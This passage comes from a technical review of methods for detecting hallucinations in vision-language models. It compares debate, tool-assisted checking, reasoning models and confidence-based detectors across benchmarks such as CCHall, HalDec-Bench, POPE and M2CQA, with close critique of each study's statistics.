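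The tools helped most with text in the image and with facts, and hardly at all with attributes. In one failure, a tool returned wrong evidence. In another, the evidence was right but GPT-4V didn't change its answer. The experiments used claims that came with the benchmark, so the scores don't include mistakes from step 1.

These results are now mainly of historical interest, because GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision and the models that wrote the captions and answers all date from 2023.

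### The three methods on CCHall

Zhang and colleagues ran VDGD and debate on all nine of their models. Accuracy is in percent:

| Model | Direct | Reason-first | VDGD | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.1 | 74.8 | 69.1 | 77.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 44.5 | 54.9 | 55.7 | 59.1 |
| Pixtral-12B | 35.0 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 51.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 38.1 | 42.3 | 38.1 | 36.3 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 35.6 | 39.1 | 37.1 | 33.4 |
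| InternVL2-8B | 34.0 | 36.7 | 34.4 | 34.3 |
| InternVL2-4B | 27.7 | 15.5 | 24.2 | 20.8 |
| InternVL2-2B | 25.3 | 21.7 | 17.0 | 12.7 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 24.9 | 25.2 | 21.8 | 20.9 |

Debate beats the direct prompt by 10 to 17 points for the top three models, but the single instruction "Let's think step by step" achieves most of that gain. Compared with the reason-first prompt, debate adds 2.7 points for GPT-4o, 4.2 for Gemini and 5.5 for Pixtral. All three gains exceed a cautious estimate of sampling error, about 2 points.

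VDGD scores 5.7 points below the reason-first prompt on GPT-4o, and its small leads on Gemini and Pixtral could be sampling error. A general description may well leave out the detail that decides the question. For example, a description of the market that doesn't mention the space under the stall doesn't help decide whether a cat or a dog is asleep there.

With debate, Qwen2-VL-7B and Llama scored about 2 points below their direct scores and 6 below their reason-first scores. This fits Lin and colleagues' observation, made while looking for suitable debaters, that weaker models gave in too soon. The three smallest models lost accuracy with both methods, with InternVL2-2B falling to 12.7%. Many of their answers were probably unreadable, as with their other scores far below chance. InternVL2-4B lost less with VDGD than with plain reasoning, perhaps for the same reason.

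Zhang and colleagues tested UniHD only on Gemini 1.5 Flash, where it scored 61.8%, 2.7 points above debate and 6.9 above the reason-first prompt. They credit the outside tools and web search, but translation may explain much of the gain. Some of the tools handle only certain languages, so the team first translated all non-English text into English. CCHall's non-English answers were machine translations from English, and translating them back should nearly restore the original wording. Gemini could then compare two English sentences, while with the other prompts it had to read the Welsh or Swahili itself. Testing the reason-first prompt with the same translations would have shown how much the tools added.

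The system's 3,532 web searches probably contributed little, because a search engine can't determine whether a particular photograph has a cat in it. The paper reports that UniHD was the most accurate method on every dataset, but VDGD scored higher on AMBER (58.9% against 56.2%).

### Newer models without tools

Tools around an older model may be worth less than a better model. In *HalDec-Bench*, Saito and colleagues compared UniHD with four VLMs that had no tools. The scores are AUROC in percent:

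| Detector | GPT-4o's captions | Stable Diffusion 3.5 images |
|---|---|---|
| UniHD | 62.6 | 71.0 |
| Llama-4 (109B) | 67.7 | 81.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL (32B) | 66.1 | 68.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 65.8 | 68.7 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 61.0 | 63.7 |

Only Llama-4 beat UniHD on both the captions and the images. Qwen2.5-VL and GPT-4.1-mini beat it on the captions but were about level with it on the images, given the sampling error. Gemma was about level with it on the captions and behind it on the images.

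The comparison has two weaknesses. Saito and colleagues don't name the VLM that ran UniHD, so its low score may be due more to an old model than to a weak method. Also, with its published prompt, UniHD outputs one of two labels, while the other detectors give scores from 0 to 100. If Saito and colleagues calculated UniHD's AUROC from those labels, the many ties probably lowered it.

### OmniHallu: three models and a stronger judge

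A fairer test would use the same model with and without tools. *OmniHallu* (Yang, Li and colleagues, September 2026) comes closer to this. Its detector extends UniHD's approach to video and audio. For images, GPT-4.1 splits the text into claims, and a newer version of Grounding DINO checks the objects. Three VLMs (Qwen2.5-VL-72B, InternVL2.5-78B and GPT-4.1) separately judge attributes, relations and events, and the system takes a majority vote. A final model then gives the verdict based on the vote and the evidence.

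Their benchmark has 10,000 samples. They kept a sample only if all three annotators agreed, which removed about 24% of the candidates and probably many of the hardest cases. Macro-F1 on the image tasks was:

| Detector | Text about images | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, self-check | 76.9 | 75.2 |
| GPT-4.1 with UniHD | 78.9 | 78.5 |
| OmniHallu, GPT-4.1 as final judge | 78.4 | 76.8 |
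| OmniHallu, GPT-5.2 as final judge | 83.0 | 81.8 |

The paper's main result is in the last row, where OmniHallu beats UniHD by 4.1 and 3.4 points. With GPT-4.1 as the final judge, OmniHallu falls slightly behind UniHD on both tasks, so its advantage on images seems to come from GPT-5.2. The paper gives no score for GPT-5.2 alone, so the rest of the system may add little to it.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-5.2 gave their system, OmniHallu, a stronger base, but point out that with GPT-4.1 it still beat the baselines by 1.3 to 1.9 points on video and audio. Those baselines were single open models such as Qwen2.5-VL-72B, however, so OmniHallu still had the advantage of using another model.

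Small differences in these results should be treated with caution. OmniHallu reports 83% precision on true claims, but its other figures (precision and recall on hallucinated claims, and recall on true ones) imply about 79%. Averaging over several subsets could explain the gap, but if 79% is right, macro-F1 would be about a point lower.

UniHD's advantage over self-checking is more consistent. On text about images, it scored 2.0 points higher with GPT-4.1 and 2.7 points higher with Gemini 2.5 Pro, close to its lead over two-shot self-checking in 2024. Tools seem to give a small, repeatable gain when both methods use the same model.

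### The price of the extra calls

Yang and colleagues estimate the cost of each method per sample, averaged over tasks:

| Method | Model or tool calls | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-check with GPT-4.1 | 1 | 3 s | $0.02 |
| UniHD | 4–6 | 12 s | $0.08 |
| OmniHallu | 5–8 | 15 s | $0.12 |
| OmniHallu with a trained filter | 1.7–2.8 | 6 s | $0.05 |

With GPT-4.1, UniHD therefore costs about four times as much as self-checking and scores 2 points higher on text about images. VDGD calls the model twice. A full HalluciMAD debate takes roughly five to eight calls, depending on whether A answers its follow-up questions in one call and whether the judge is needed.

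None of these comparisons gives the methods equal compute, for example by comparing a six-call debate with a majority vote over six reason-first answers. Averaging several lines of reasoning helped Llama-4 on HalDec-Bench, so voting could plausibly achieve much of debate's improvement over a single reason-first answer on CCHall, at least for GPT-4o.

OmniHallu's gains may also come partly from voting. On text about images, its macro-F1 was 77.6 with one expert model, 80.5 with two and 83.0 with three. The experts are different models, so they should share fewer mistakes than repeated runs of one model. Splitting the text into claims mattered more, since the score fell by 7.9 points without it.

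The trained filter, a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that Yang and colleagues trained on 6,000 of the benchmark's samples, saves money by sending only the difficult cases to the experts. It classifies the claims it is confident about and passes on the rest, about 34% of samples. This combination reached a macro-F1 of 80.5, and the filter alone reached 78.9. Both are overall scores, so they aren't directly comparable with the scores for individual tasks. Training on the same benchmark also gives the filter an advantage that it might lose on captions from other models.

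## Models trained to reason at length

Developers train reasoning models to write long reasoning before answering, whereas debate and outside tools add steps around a model. Small reasoning models from 2025 answered questions about images less accurately than the models they were built from. In the frontier models of late 2026, extra reasoning improves answers about images, but far less than it improves answers about text.

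### When a direct prompt doesn't switch reasoning off

Models learn to reason at length from written examples of reasoning, reinforcement learning, or both. This training changes the model itself, whereas a reason-first prompt changes only the input, so the same model can also answer directly when given a different prompt.

Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025), in *Journey Before Destination*, point out that VLMs trained to reason at length do so whatever form the prompt takes. For example, Ma, Suo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models*, gave POPE's questions to the 2025 model R1-Onevision-7B with the instruction "Please answer this question in one word." The model still writes its reasoning in a separate section before that word. A "direct" score for such a model is therefore based on answers given after reasoning, and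 comparing it with the score under "Let's think step by step" compares two amounts of reasoning.

A clean no-reasoning condition is hard to get. Some models have a setting that turns reasoning off, which Wang and colleagues used in parts of their PVFH-Bench experiment. But a model trained to reason may do badly without it for reasons unrelated to the question. Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, tested a text-only reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, on the science questions of ARC-Challenge. It scored 87.9% with reasoning and 67.4% without. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an ordinary model of the same size, scored 90.5% without reasoning, so the questions hardly required reasoning. The reasoning model probably lost 20 points because it had to answer in a way it wasn't trained to.

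The other option is to compare a reasoning model with the model it was built from. This avoids the unfamiliar format, but the two models differ in training as well as in whether they reason.

### Reasoning models and their base models

In *More Thinking, Less Seeing?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared eight reasoning models with the Qwen2.5-VL base models they were built from, which had 3 or 7 billion parameters, on five benchmarks that test perception and hallucination. The reasoning models did worse at both sizes. On four of the benchmarks, the base model scored highest, followed by models trained only with reinforcement learning, then models also trained on written examples.

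Liu and colleagues conclude that the reasoning itself causes the hallucinations. Their comparison doesn't establish this, because training on mathematics problems could weaken a model's use of images even if the model wrote no reasoning. They also tested models with the reasoning section left empty. Accuracy on perception questions fell, but it should have risen if writing the reasoning were the main problem. This test is also inconclusive, because the unfamiliar format of an empty section could have lowered accuracy.

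They then varied the length of the reasoning in three ways:

- They set a limit on the number of tokens.
- They stopped the model partway and added "Wait" so that it continued.
- They took the average difference between the model's internal states in long and short reasoning, and added a multiple of that difference while the model was writing.

Accuracy usually rose as reasoning got longer, then fell. Mathematics problems benefited from longer reasoning, while perception questions did best with short or moderate reasoning. A fixed instruction to "think longer" could therefore improve a model's answers to mathematics problems but worsen its answers to perception questions.

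Comparisons between models are less informative about length. The table shows accuracy on the 500 perception questions of RH-Bench, Liu and colleagues' own benchmark, for the models with 7 billion parameters:

| Model | Training | Accuracy | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-OneVision | Examples, then reinforcement | 55.7% | 163 |
| OpenVLThinker | Examples, then reinforcement | 59.2% | 188 |
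| MM-R1 | Reinforcement only | 60.3% | 140 |
| MM-Eureka | Reinforcement only | 62.0% | 140 |
| Ocean-R1 | Reinforcement only | 62.3% | 90 |
| ThinkLite-VL | Reinforcement only | 63.3% | 110 |

The two models with the longest responses have the lowest accuracy, but they are also the only two that learned from written examples. With 500 questions, a gap of less than about 6 points could be sampling error, and most of the gaps in the table are smaller than that.

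Liu and colleagues also propose a single score, RH-AUC, for how well a model balances reasoning and perception. They run the model at several reasoning lengths, plot perception accuracy against reasoning accuracy, rescale both to range from 0 to 1, and measure the area under the curve. The rescaling seems to remove much of the difference in overall accuracy between models. ThinkLite-VL has the best perception accuracy in the table and an RH-AUC of 0.52, while the smaller Ocean-R1-3B has 0.53 with a perception accuracy of only 52.8%. RH-AUC is therefore a poor guide to which model makes the fewest mistakes about images.

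### Attention to the image

Liu and colleagues attribute the extra hallucinations to reduced attention to the image. They found that a reasoning model attended less to image tokens and more to instruction tokens than its base model did. When they lengthened the reasoning, attention to the image fell further.

Part of this fall would occur even if the model gave every token equal weight, because the attention weights at each step add up to 1 and every new token takes a share. With 500 image tokens and 100 prompt tokens, the image would receive 83% of the attention. After 400 tokens of reasoning, it would receive 50%. The steering that lengthened the reasoning could also have changed the attention directly.

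A stronger test is to move attention back to the image and see whether the answers improve. Pan, Xu and Shen (2026), in *The Image Still Has a Say*, did this with six VLMs that reason when prompted. Their method, TVER, leaves the reasoning unchanged and intervenes while the model writes its final answer. It shifts a limited amount of attention from the last piece of reasoning and from text that names the chosen option to the quarter of the image tokens most relevant to the question.

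Accuracy rose in all 30 combinations of model and benchmark, by 2.6 points on average. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the method corrected between 7.2% and 17.8% of wrong answers, depending on the benchmark, and made between 1.4% and 3.4% of right answers wrong. This is good evidence that some errors come from too little use of the image at the end. But more than four fifths of the wrong answers stayed wrong, which suggests that most errors have other causes. The best of four existing methods that need no training was only 0.7 points behind on average. All of this requires access to the model's internals.

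Pan and colleagues also examined when wrong options pull ahead, by taking questions that Qwen2.5-VL-7B got wrong and scoring the options after 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the reasoning. In 33.8% of the errors, the wrong option was ahead by the halfway point and stayed ahead. On average, the correct option was slightly ahead before any reasoning (0.285 against 0.268) and behind after the first quarter (0.266 against 0.285).

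The analysis measured the image's contribution by replacing it with a blank, blurred or unrelated one. Even at the end of the reasoning, when the text had already led the model to the wrong option, the real image raised the correct option's score by 0.074 and the wrong option's by only 0.015. Because the analysis covers only wrong answers, it leaves out every case where reasoning moved a model from a wrong option to the right one. It therefore shows how reasoning can go wrong, but not how often it does more harm than good.

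### From reasoning to answer

If a model invents an object in its reasoning, such as a laptop, it may repeat it in its answer. Ma and colleagues tested this by scoring R1-Onevision-7B's reasoning and answers separately. They used POPE and Object HalBench, where the model describes an image in detail, and ran every experiment three times.

Hallucination rates in the reasoning and in the answers had a correlation above 0.96. Excluding attention to the instructions, the model gave less than 4% of its attention to the image while writing the answer, and nearly all the rest to its reasoning. The correlation alone doesn't show that the reasoning caused the errors in the answers, since a single misreading of the image could cause errors in both.

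Experiments that change the reasoning or its inputs are better evidence. Ding and Zhang's planted mistakes reduced accuracy to about the level of guessing. *Lost in Perception* (2026) instead corrected mistakes, giving models verified captions for what they had misread in the figures of physics and geometry problems. The models then solved a substantial share of the problems they had failed, but not all of them, so misreading the figures wasn't the only obstacle. The study tested five models, none of them frontier models.

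Uppaal and colleagues provide evidence that the link is weaker than Ma and colleagues' correlation suggests. They split the reasoning of four 7-billion-parameter models into sentences and used Claude 4 Sonnet to identify the ones that describe the image and judge their accuracy. Their "unfaithful perception rate" is the share of those sentences that are wrong. The models sometimes answered correctly after describing the image inaccurately, and sometimes answered wrongly after an accurate description.

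They then tried to clean up the reasoning. A detector finds the first false sentence, the model rewrites it, and the reasoning continues from there. The table shows results for ThinkLite-VL on MMVP, in percent:

| Detector of false sentences | Unfaithful perception rate | Answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4 | 35.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.7 | 39.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 2.1 | 32.0 |
| ThinkLite-VL itself | 6.5 | 33.3 |

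Qwen2.5-VL-72B removed nearly as many false sentences as Claude did, but accuracy fell by 3 points with Qwen and rose by 4.7 points with Claude. MMVP has only 300 questions, so neither change clearly exceeds sampling error. Still, if most wrong answers came from false sentences in the reasoning, removing three quarters of those sentences should have raised accuracy with both detectors.

The last row shows that ThinkLite-VL missed most of its own false sentences, which matters more for anyone who wants a model to check itself. In a separate test, its F1 for finding them was 30.8%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 97.8%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score is probably too high, because the answer key came from Claude 4 Sonnet, a closely related model. Claude 4 Sonnet's accuracy ratings had a correlation of only 0.69 with human ratings.

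False statements in the input don't always lower accuracy. *HIVE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave VLMs an image with either a faithful or a hallucinated caption. Accuracy was higher with the hallucinated caption in 14 of 16 combinations of four models and four datasets. On PlantVillage, a dataset of plant leaf pictures, Claude 3 Sonnet scored 72.5% with hallucinated captions and 55.3% with faithful ones.

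The result is plausible because He and colleagues count unverifiable speculation as hallucination, so a caption that guesses a leaf's disease may be labeled a hallucination and still contain the right answer. On GQA's everyday photographs, where guessing helps less, the effect ranged from a loss of 2.0 points to a gain of 2.9. The main lesson for detection is that a false sentence in the reasoning casts doubt on the verdict but doesn't prove it wrong.

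### Associative steps and a penalty for unsupported words

Ma and colleagues also asked which parts of the reasoning contain the hallucinations. They divided the reasoning into "normal" steps and "divergent" ones, in which the model reasons by association. For the market photograph, "There are two green melons next to a brass scale" would be a normal step, while "A stall like this needs a way to take payments, so the flat object may be a laptop" would be divergent. GPT-5 labelled the steps, and three graduate-level annotators checked its labels.

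Divergent steps had about five times the hallucination rate of normal ones. Some of that difference may come from the labels. If a step counts as divergent because it goes beyond what the image shows, it is almost by definition more likely to contain a hallucination.

The remedy doesn't need these labels. It uses a score called visual entropy, which measures whether a word is linked to a particular part of the image. At each of the m image positions, the model's internal state gives some probability pᵢ(w) to the word w. The score is

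E(w) = −Σ pᵢ(w) log pᵢ(w) / log m.

Visual entropy runs from 0 to 1 only if the probabilities are first rescaled to add up to 1 across the positions, a step missing from the printed formula. For example, in an image with four positions, if "cat" has 97% of its total probability at one position and 1% at each of the others, its visual entropy is 0.12. If the probability for "laptop" is spread evenly, its visual entropy is 1.

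When the next word's visual entropy exceeds 0.5, the method multiplies each candidate's probability by e^(−0.75E). This reduces "laptop" to 47% of its original probability and "cat" to 91%. The penalty can at most roughly halve one word's probability relative to another's, so it changes the outcome only when the candidates' probabilities were already close.

The share of R1-Onevision-7B's descriptions with at least one invented object fell from 23.2% to 15.8% on Object HalBench. Accuracy on MathVista's visual mathematics problems rose from 64.1% to 65.0%, so the penalty didn't make the model worse at reasoning. Two other reasoning models improved by similar amounts. The main results don't include the length of the descriptions, which also affects how many contain an invented object.

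POPE doesn't have that weakness. The accuracy and F1 scores reveal how many present and absent objects R1-Onevision-7B accepted, before and after the penalty:

| POPE version | Accuracy | Present objects accepted | Absent objects accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 81.2% → 83.5% | 67% → 67% | 5% → under 1% |
| Popular | 80.4% → 82.2% | 67% → 67% | 6% → 3% |
| Adversarial | 78.5% → 81.6% | 69% → 67% | 12% → 4% |

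On the adversarial version, d′ rose from about 1.7 to 2.2, so the penalty improved discrimination as well as making the model slightly stricter. The table also shows that the model's main problem on POPE was missing objects that were present, rather than hallucinating absent ones. It missed about a third of them with or without the penalty, unless the scoring counted unreadable answers as "no". A reasoning model can therefore score badly on a hallucination benchmark because it is too strict about answering "yes".

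Ma and colleagues tested whether it matters where the penalty is applied, using another reasoning model, PixelReasoner-7B. Applying it only to high-entropy steps reduced the share of descriptions with an invented object from 22.0% to 15.4%, while applying it only to the other steps hardly changed the share (21.8%). The second result was nearly guaranteed, because a penalty on high-entropy words can't do much in steps where the leading words have low entropy. Applying the penalty to all steps gave 16.1% but lowered accuracy on MathVista by 1.2 points, which is better evidence that ordinary reasoning steps should not be penalized.

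### Frontier models in late 2026

Liu and colleagues, Ma and colleagues, and Uppaal and colleagues used reasoning models with at most 7 billion parameters, most of them from 2025. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 much newer models on 544 prompts that are easy for people. In one, the model must count the mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four close variants, and the models answered repeatedly, so the benchmark measures consistency as well as accuracy.

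The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across the benchmark. Extra reasoning helped far less with visual perception than with text and symbolic tasks.

Liu and colleagues' small models lost accuracy when the reasoning became too long, but the newer models still gained a little from more of it. The 73% is harder to interpret. The benchmark includes an original prompt only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 failed it at least once in four tries, so it leaves out tasks those models had already mastered. If they had mastered more text tasks than visual ones, the remaining prompts would overstate vision's share of the problem in ordinary use.

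Two other benchmarks from late 2026 also point to perception as a source of failure. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classifies 8,573 failed answers by 24 models to image questions that call for intuition. Perception errors caused 53% of the failures, and abstract reasoning errors caused only 5%. Most of the rest were wrong inferences about things the image implies but doesn't show. The largest single cause, at 21%, was missing a decisive visual cue, which reasoning can do little to correct.

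Counting remains especially hard. On *HumanSightBench* (2026), whose tested models include GPT-6 Astra, models solved an average of only 16.0% of the counting questions within three tries. All the models failed on the same 61.8% of the questions. If counting the melons is as hard as these questions, a second model would often be no help in checking the number. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* also found that when five or more models failed a task, a median of 80% of them failed for the same reason.

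None of these three benchmarks require the model to judge whether a given statement is true. Wang and colleagues' PVFH-Bench sets a similar task for models from 2025 and 2026. Turning reasoning on raised their accuracy on direct questions about absent lookalikes by only 2 points. Both kinds of evidence suggest that long reasoning does little for a simple visual check, but they don't rule out larger gains on statements that combine several details, such as a full caption.

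### Detectors that read a model's confidence

The detectors discussed so far mostly check a statement against the image. Other detectors use signals from the model that wrote the statement, such as the probability it gave to each word or how often its answers to the same question agree. Reasoning can make these signals less useful.

Suppose a VLM has to name the colour of the cat in the market photograph. Over many attempts, 60% of its reasoning concludes that the cat is grey and 40% that it is black. Once the reasoning has reached a conclusion, the model gives 99% probability to the matching answer. A detector that reads the probability of the answer would find 99% confidence whether the answer was "grey" or "black". In symbols, with x for the input, r for the reasoning and v for the answer,

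P(v | x) = Σ P(r | x) · P(v | x, r),

where the sum runs over all possible reasoning r. The model's uncertainty is now in P(r | x), the choice of reasoning, while P(v | x, r) is close to 1. Repeating the whole process would reveal the 60/40 split, so detectors that compare several answers should hold up better.

Cheng and colleagues tested this on text-only models. In a first experiment with multiple-choice questions, they measured how well the probability of the chosen answer separated right answers from wrong ones. The table shows each model without and then with a chain-of-thought prompt, in percent:

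| Model | Questions | Accuracy | AUROC of answer probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | ARC-Challenge | 90.5 → 97.7 | 86.0 → 77.4 |
| | CommonsenseQA | 90.2 → 95.0 | 79.8 → 74.7 |
| | MMLU | 80.8 → 91.6 | 80.0 → 76.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | ARC-Challenge | 67.4 → 87.9 | 78.2 → 70.2 |
| | CommonsenseQA | 59.3 → 72.4 | 73.1 → 68.3 |
| | MMLU | 54.6 → 77.4 | 71.8 → 64.2 |

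Accuracy rose and AUROC fell in every case. Llama gave only about 27 wrong answers on ARC-Challenge with reasoning, so its AUROC there could easily be off by 7 points or more. The drops on MMLU, which has 14,042 questions, are far too large to be sampling error. AUROC may have fallen partly because reasoning corrects the mistakes that were easiest to detect and leaves the harder ones.

With reasoning, fewer mistakes can go undetected even though the AUROC is lower, because the model makes fewer mistakes. An estimate for Llama on MMLU assumes that the detector's scores for right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, and that it wrongly flags 20% of the right answers. Out of 1,000 answers without reasoning, 192 are wrong and the detector misses about 70 of them. With reasoning, 84 are wrong and it misses about 37, which is a larger share of the mistakes but only about half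 as many.

The main experiment used open questions and news summaries. It combined three chain-of-thought prompts, four models, four datasets, eight detectors and two ways of deciding whether an answer was correct, for a total of 768 comparisons. AUROC fell in 440 of them, or 57%. The published counts give this breakdown, with 96 comparisons per detector:

| Detector | Signal | Comparisons where AUROC fell |
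|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT-Prompt | The model's judgment of whether repeated answers support the statement | 68 |
| Sharpness | Internal states | 68 |
| Perplexity | Word probabilities | 64 |
| SelfCheckGPT-NLI | Contradictions between repeated answers | 56 |
| Hidden score | Internal states | 53 |
| EigenScore | Spread of repeated answers in the model's internal states | 48 |
| Verbalised certainty | The confidence the model states | 42 |
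| Attention score | Attention | 41 |

The figure for verbalised certainty is the total of 440 minus the counts for the other seven. It conflicts with Cheng and colleagues' conclusion that detectors based on self-evaluation suffer most, since they include verbalised certainty in that group, along with SelfCheckGPT-Prompt. Still, their example shows how stated confidence can fail. Asked for Walter Matthau's first film, a model answered wrongly both with and without reasoning. With reasoning, it added a phrase about reliable sources such as IMDb, and its stated certainty rose from 0.2 to 1.0. Repeated answers occasionally included the correct film, which indicated some uncertainty.

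The results also depend on how the study judged correctness. For the seven detectors with separate counts, AUROC fell in 66% of comparisons when an answer had to match the reference text, but in 53% when it had to match in meaning. These percentages count a drop of 0.1 points the same as a drop of 10. There is therefore fairly strong evidence that reasoning weakens answer probabilities on multiple-choice questions, but modest evidence that it weakens detectors in general.

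*Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven detectors that use a VLM's internal signals or word probabilities while it writes captions, on 5,000 photographs and six VLMs. A baseline that scores each object only by how late it appears in the caption nearly matched the best detector, with an average AUROC of 80.5% compared with 81.3%. A detector based on word probability averaged 70.3%.

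Some detectors also seem to rely on an object's position in the text. When Chen and colleagues deleted the sentences before an object, two attention-based detectors rated it as less likely to be hallucinated. When they replaced those sentences with uninformative text instead, the ratings changed much less. They estimated that position alone explained 93% of the change for one detector and 98% for the other. With LLaVA-1.5-13B, both detectors also worked almost as well when they replaced the photograph with a blank grey image.

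These results also weaken the case that declining attention to the image causes hallucinations in long reasoning. As a text gets longer, attention to the image falls and hallucinations become more common, so the two would be correlated even if neither caused the other.

An object's position in a caption stops being useful for detecting hallucinations when the order of description changes. When Chen and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5-13B to describe the smallest and least obvious objects first, the two attention-based detectors fell to nearly chance. The experiments cover captions written without prior reasoning, but a true/false verdict from a reasoning model raises a similar difficulty. The verdict always comes last, so its position doesn't indicate whether it is right, and a detector that relies on position would need another signal.

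## Why the same prompt helps in one test and hurts in another

GPT-4o gained almost 8 points on CCHall when prompted to reason before answering, but all four models tested this way on HALLUCINOGEN lost accuracy. The two tests differ in many ways besides the prompt. The table lists the main comparisons.

| Test | What the detector judges | Who wrote it | Baseline | Place of the added reasoning | Measure | Models | Languages | Effect |
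|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCHall | Two answers, with four possible labels | Source datasets (true), Gemini 1.5 Pro (false) | Direct | Before the verdict | Accuracy | Nine, 2024 | English and nine others | Better for six, worse for two small models |
| CCHall, self-reflective | Same | Same | Direct | After a first answer | Accuracy | Same | Same | Better for six (one within sampling error), worse for two small models |
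| M2CQA | One statement | GPT-4.1 | Direct | Before the verdict | CFHR | Four, 2025 | English, Arabic | Worse in 7 of 12 rows, better in 4 |
| M2CQA | Same | Same | Answer-first | Before the verdict | CFHR | Same | Same | Worse in 9 of 12 rows, better in 3 |
| HalDec-Bench | One caption sentence | VLMs | Answer-first | Before the score | AUROC | Two, 2025 | English | Mostly better for Llama-4, mixed for GPT-4.1-mini |
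| MHALO | Word spans in a response | Mostly VLMs | Direct | Before the tags | F1-IoU | Three, 2024 | English | Slightly better on average, mixed by set |
| LongHalQA, long texts | A description or dialogue | GPT-4V | Plain question | Before the verdict, if the model complied | Accuracy | Ten, 2024 or earlier | English | Worse for eight, mostly by little |
| HALLUCINOGEN | Whether an object is there | Researchers | Open question | Within the reply | Accuracy | Four, 2024 or earlier | English | Worse on all 12 scores |
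| PVFH-Bench | Whether an object is there | Researchers | Same question, reasoning off | Before the reply | Accuracy | Five, 2025–2026 | English | No real change on direct questions, worse on presupposing ones |

Most of these papers call the added reasoning chain-of-thought, but they compare it with different baselines: a bare verdict in CCHall, a score followed by an explanation in HalDec-Bench, and an ordinary free-text reply in HALLUCINOGEN. The choice of baseline can reverse a result. In the Arabic dialects, AIN got 20% of M2CQA's images fully right with the direct prompt, 24% when it reasoned first and 52% when it answered first. Reasoning first would therefore seem to help AIN if it were compared only with the direct prompt, but to do serious harm if it were compared only with answering first.

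The added instruction also varies between tests. Qiu and colleagues add a checklist of error types, so their experiment tests the checklist as much as the reasoning.

### Unreadable answers

Models that write at length may never reach a readable verdict. This is the best explanation for the scores far below chance on CCHall, and it could explain LLaVA-1.6-34B's large drop on LongHalQA's multiple-choice questions. It can't explain the drops on HALLUCINOGEN, where the keyword method turns every reply into a yes or a no, and it explains little on HalDec-Bench, where few outputs were unreadable.

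For the Arabic-focused models the question is open, and the published figures for Fanar conflict. Mousi and colleagues resampled their images 1,000 times to check whether each difference in CFHR was reliable. In Standard Arabic, Fanar's rate is 0.50 higher with the direct prompt than with the answer-first prompt in this check, but only 0.03 higher in the main results (0.14 against 0.11).

The check's three differences for Fanar are consistent if the direct rate was about 0.61. In that case, reasoning first lowered Fanar's rate by 0.27 compared with the direct prompt, whereas the main results show a rise of 0.20. Perhaps the two calculations used different rules to read the answers, or one of them contains a mistake. The comparison with the answer-first prompt is safer to use, because Fanar's rate is about 0.23 lower with reasoning first in both the check and the main results.

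### A moved threshold

A prompt that changes only the threshold can raise accuracy on one test and lower it on another. Gemma in Standard Arabic is close to a pure case, since its d′ was the same with the direct and reason-first prompts. With the direct prompt it accepted 93% of true statements and rejected 81% of false ones. When it reasoned first, the figures were 90% and 86%. If a share π of the statements is false, reasoning first changes accuracy by

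0.05π − 0.03(1 − π),

which is positive only when π is above 37.5%. (Rounding in the published figures means that the true break-even point could be anywhere from 25% to 50%.)

The prompt raises Gemma's accuracy on M2CQA from 85% to 87% because two thirds of the statements there are false. If Gemma's error rates on true and false statements, with and without the prompt, were the same on text where only 6.5% of the statements are false, the prompt would lower its accuracy from 92% to 90%.

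Greater strictness could therefore explain some of the gains on CCHall and on LongHalQA's long texts, where most items contain something false. Neither paper reports the figures needed to work out how much of the gains it explains.

On HALLUCINOGEN, the shift would have to go the other way. Seth and colleagues found that 72% of Qwen2-VL's wrong answers to localization questions were "yes", as were 96% of its wrong answers to counterfactual questions. Reasoning that made the model more lenient would add to its most common mistake. However, they don't give this breakdown for the step-by-step prompt.

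A threshold shift can't explain AIN's worse results in Standard Arabic, because AIN made more mistakes on both true and false statements. It also can't explain much of Llama-4's improvement in AUROC.

### Reasoning that changes the question

A model's reasoning can be sensible but address a different question from the one in the prompt. In the printed M2CQA examples, Qwen3-VL-32B rejects statements after adding conditions to them or reading them too strictly. In PVFH-Bench, Qwen3.5-Plus detected that an object was missing but treated the request for its position as one it had to fulfill.

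These examples go in opposite directions, so "reasoning changes the question" could explain almost any result. It becomes testable if the wording of the item predicts the direction. Reasoning should then lead models to reject more true statements that are loosely worded, and to make more false acceptances on questions that presuppose an object. It should add few errors of either kind on plain descriptive sentences.

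That prediction fits much of the table. M2CQA's statements often contain an interpretation, such as the claim that a lantern and warm lights "are most likely representing Ramadan celebrations", where "most likely" is open to argument. Annotators for HalDec-Bench judged whether the image shows all the details in a sentence, which is less open to argument, and Llama-4 mostly improved on that benchmark. But the prediction fails for Fanar and AIN, which accepted more of M2CQA's false statements when they reasoned before answering than when they answered first.

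### Reasoning that drifts from the image

If a model relies more on its own text and less on the image as it writes, longer reasoning should do more harm. The difference in results between HalDec-Bench, which used two or three sentences of reasoning, and M2CQA, which allowed unlimited "thinking steps", fits this idea. Liu and colleagues' results fit it too, since the small reasoning models they tested did best on perception questions when the reasoning was short or moderate in length.

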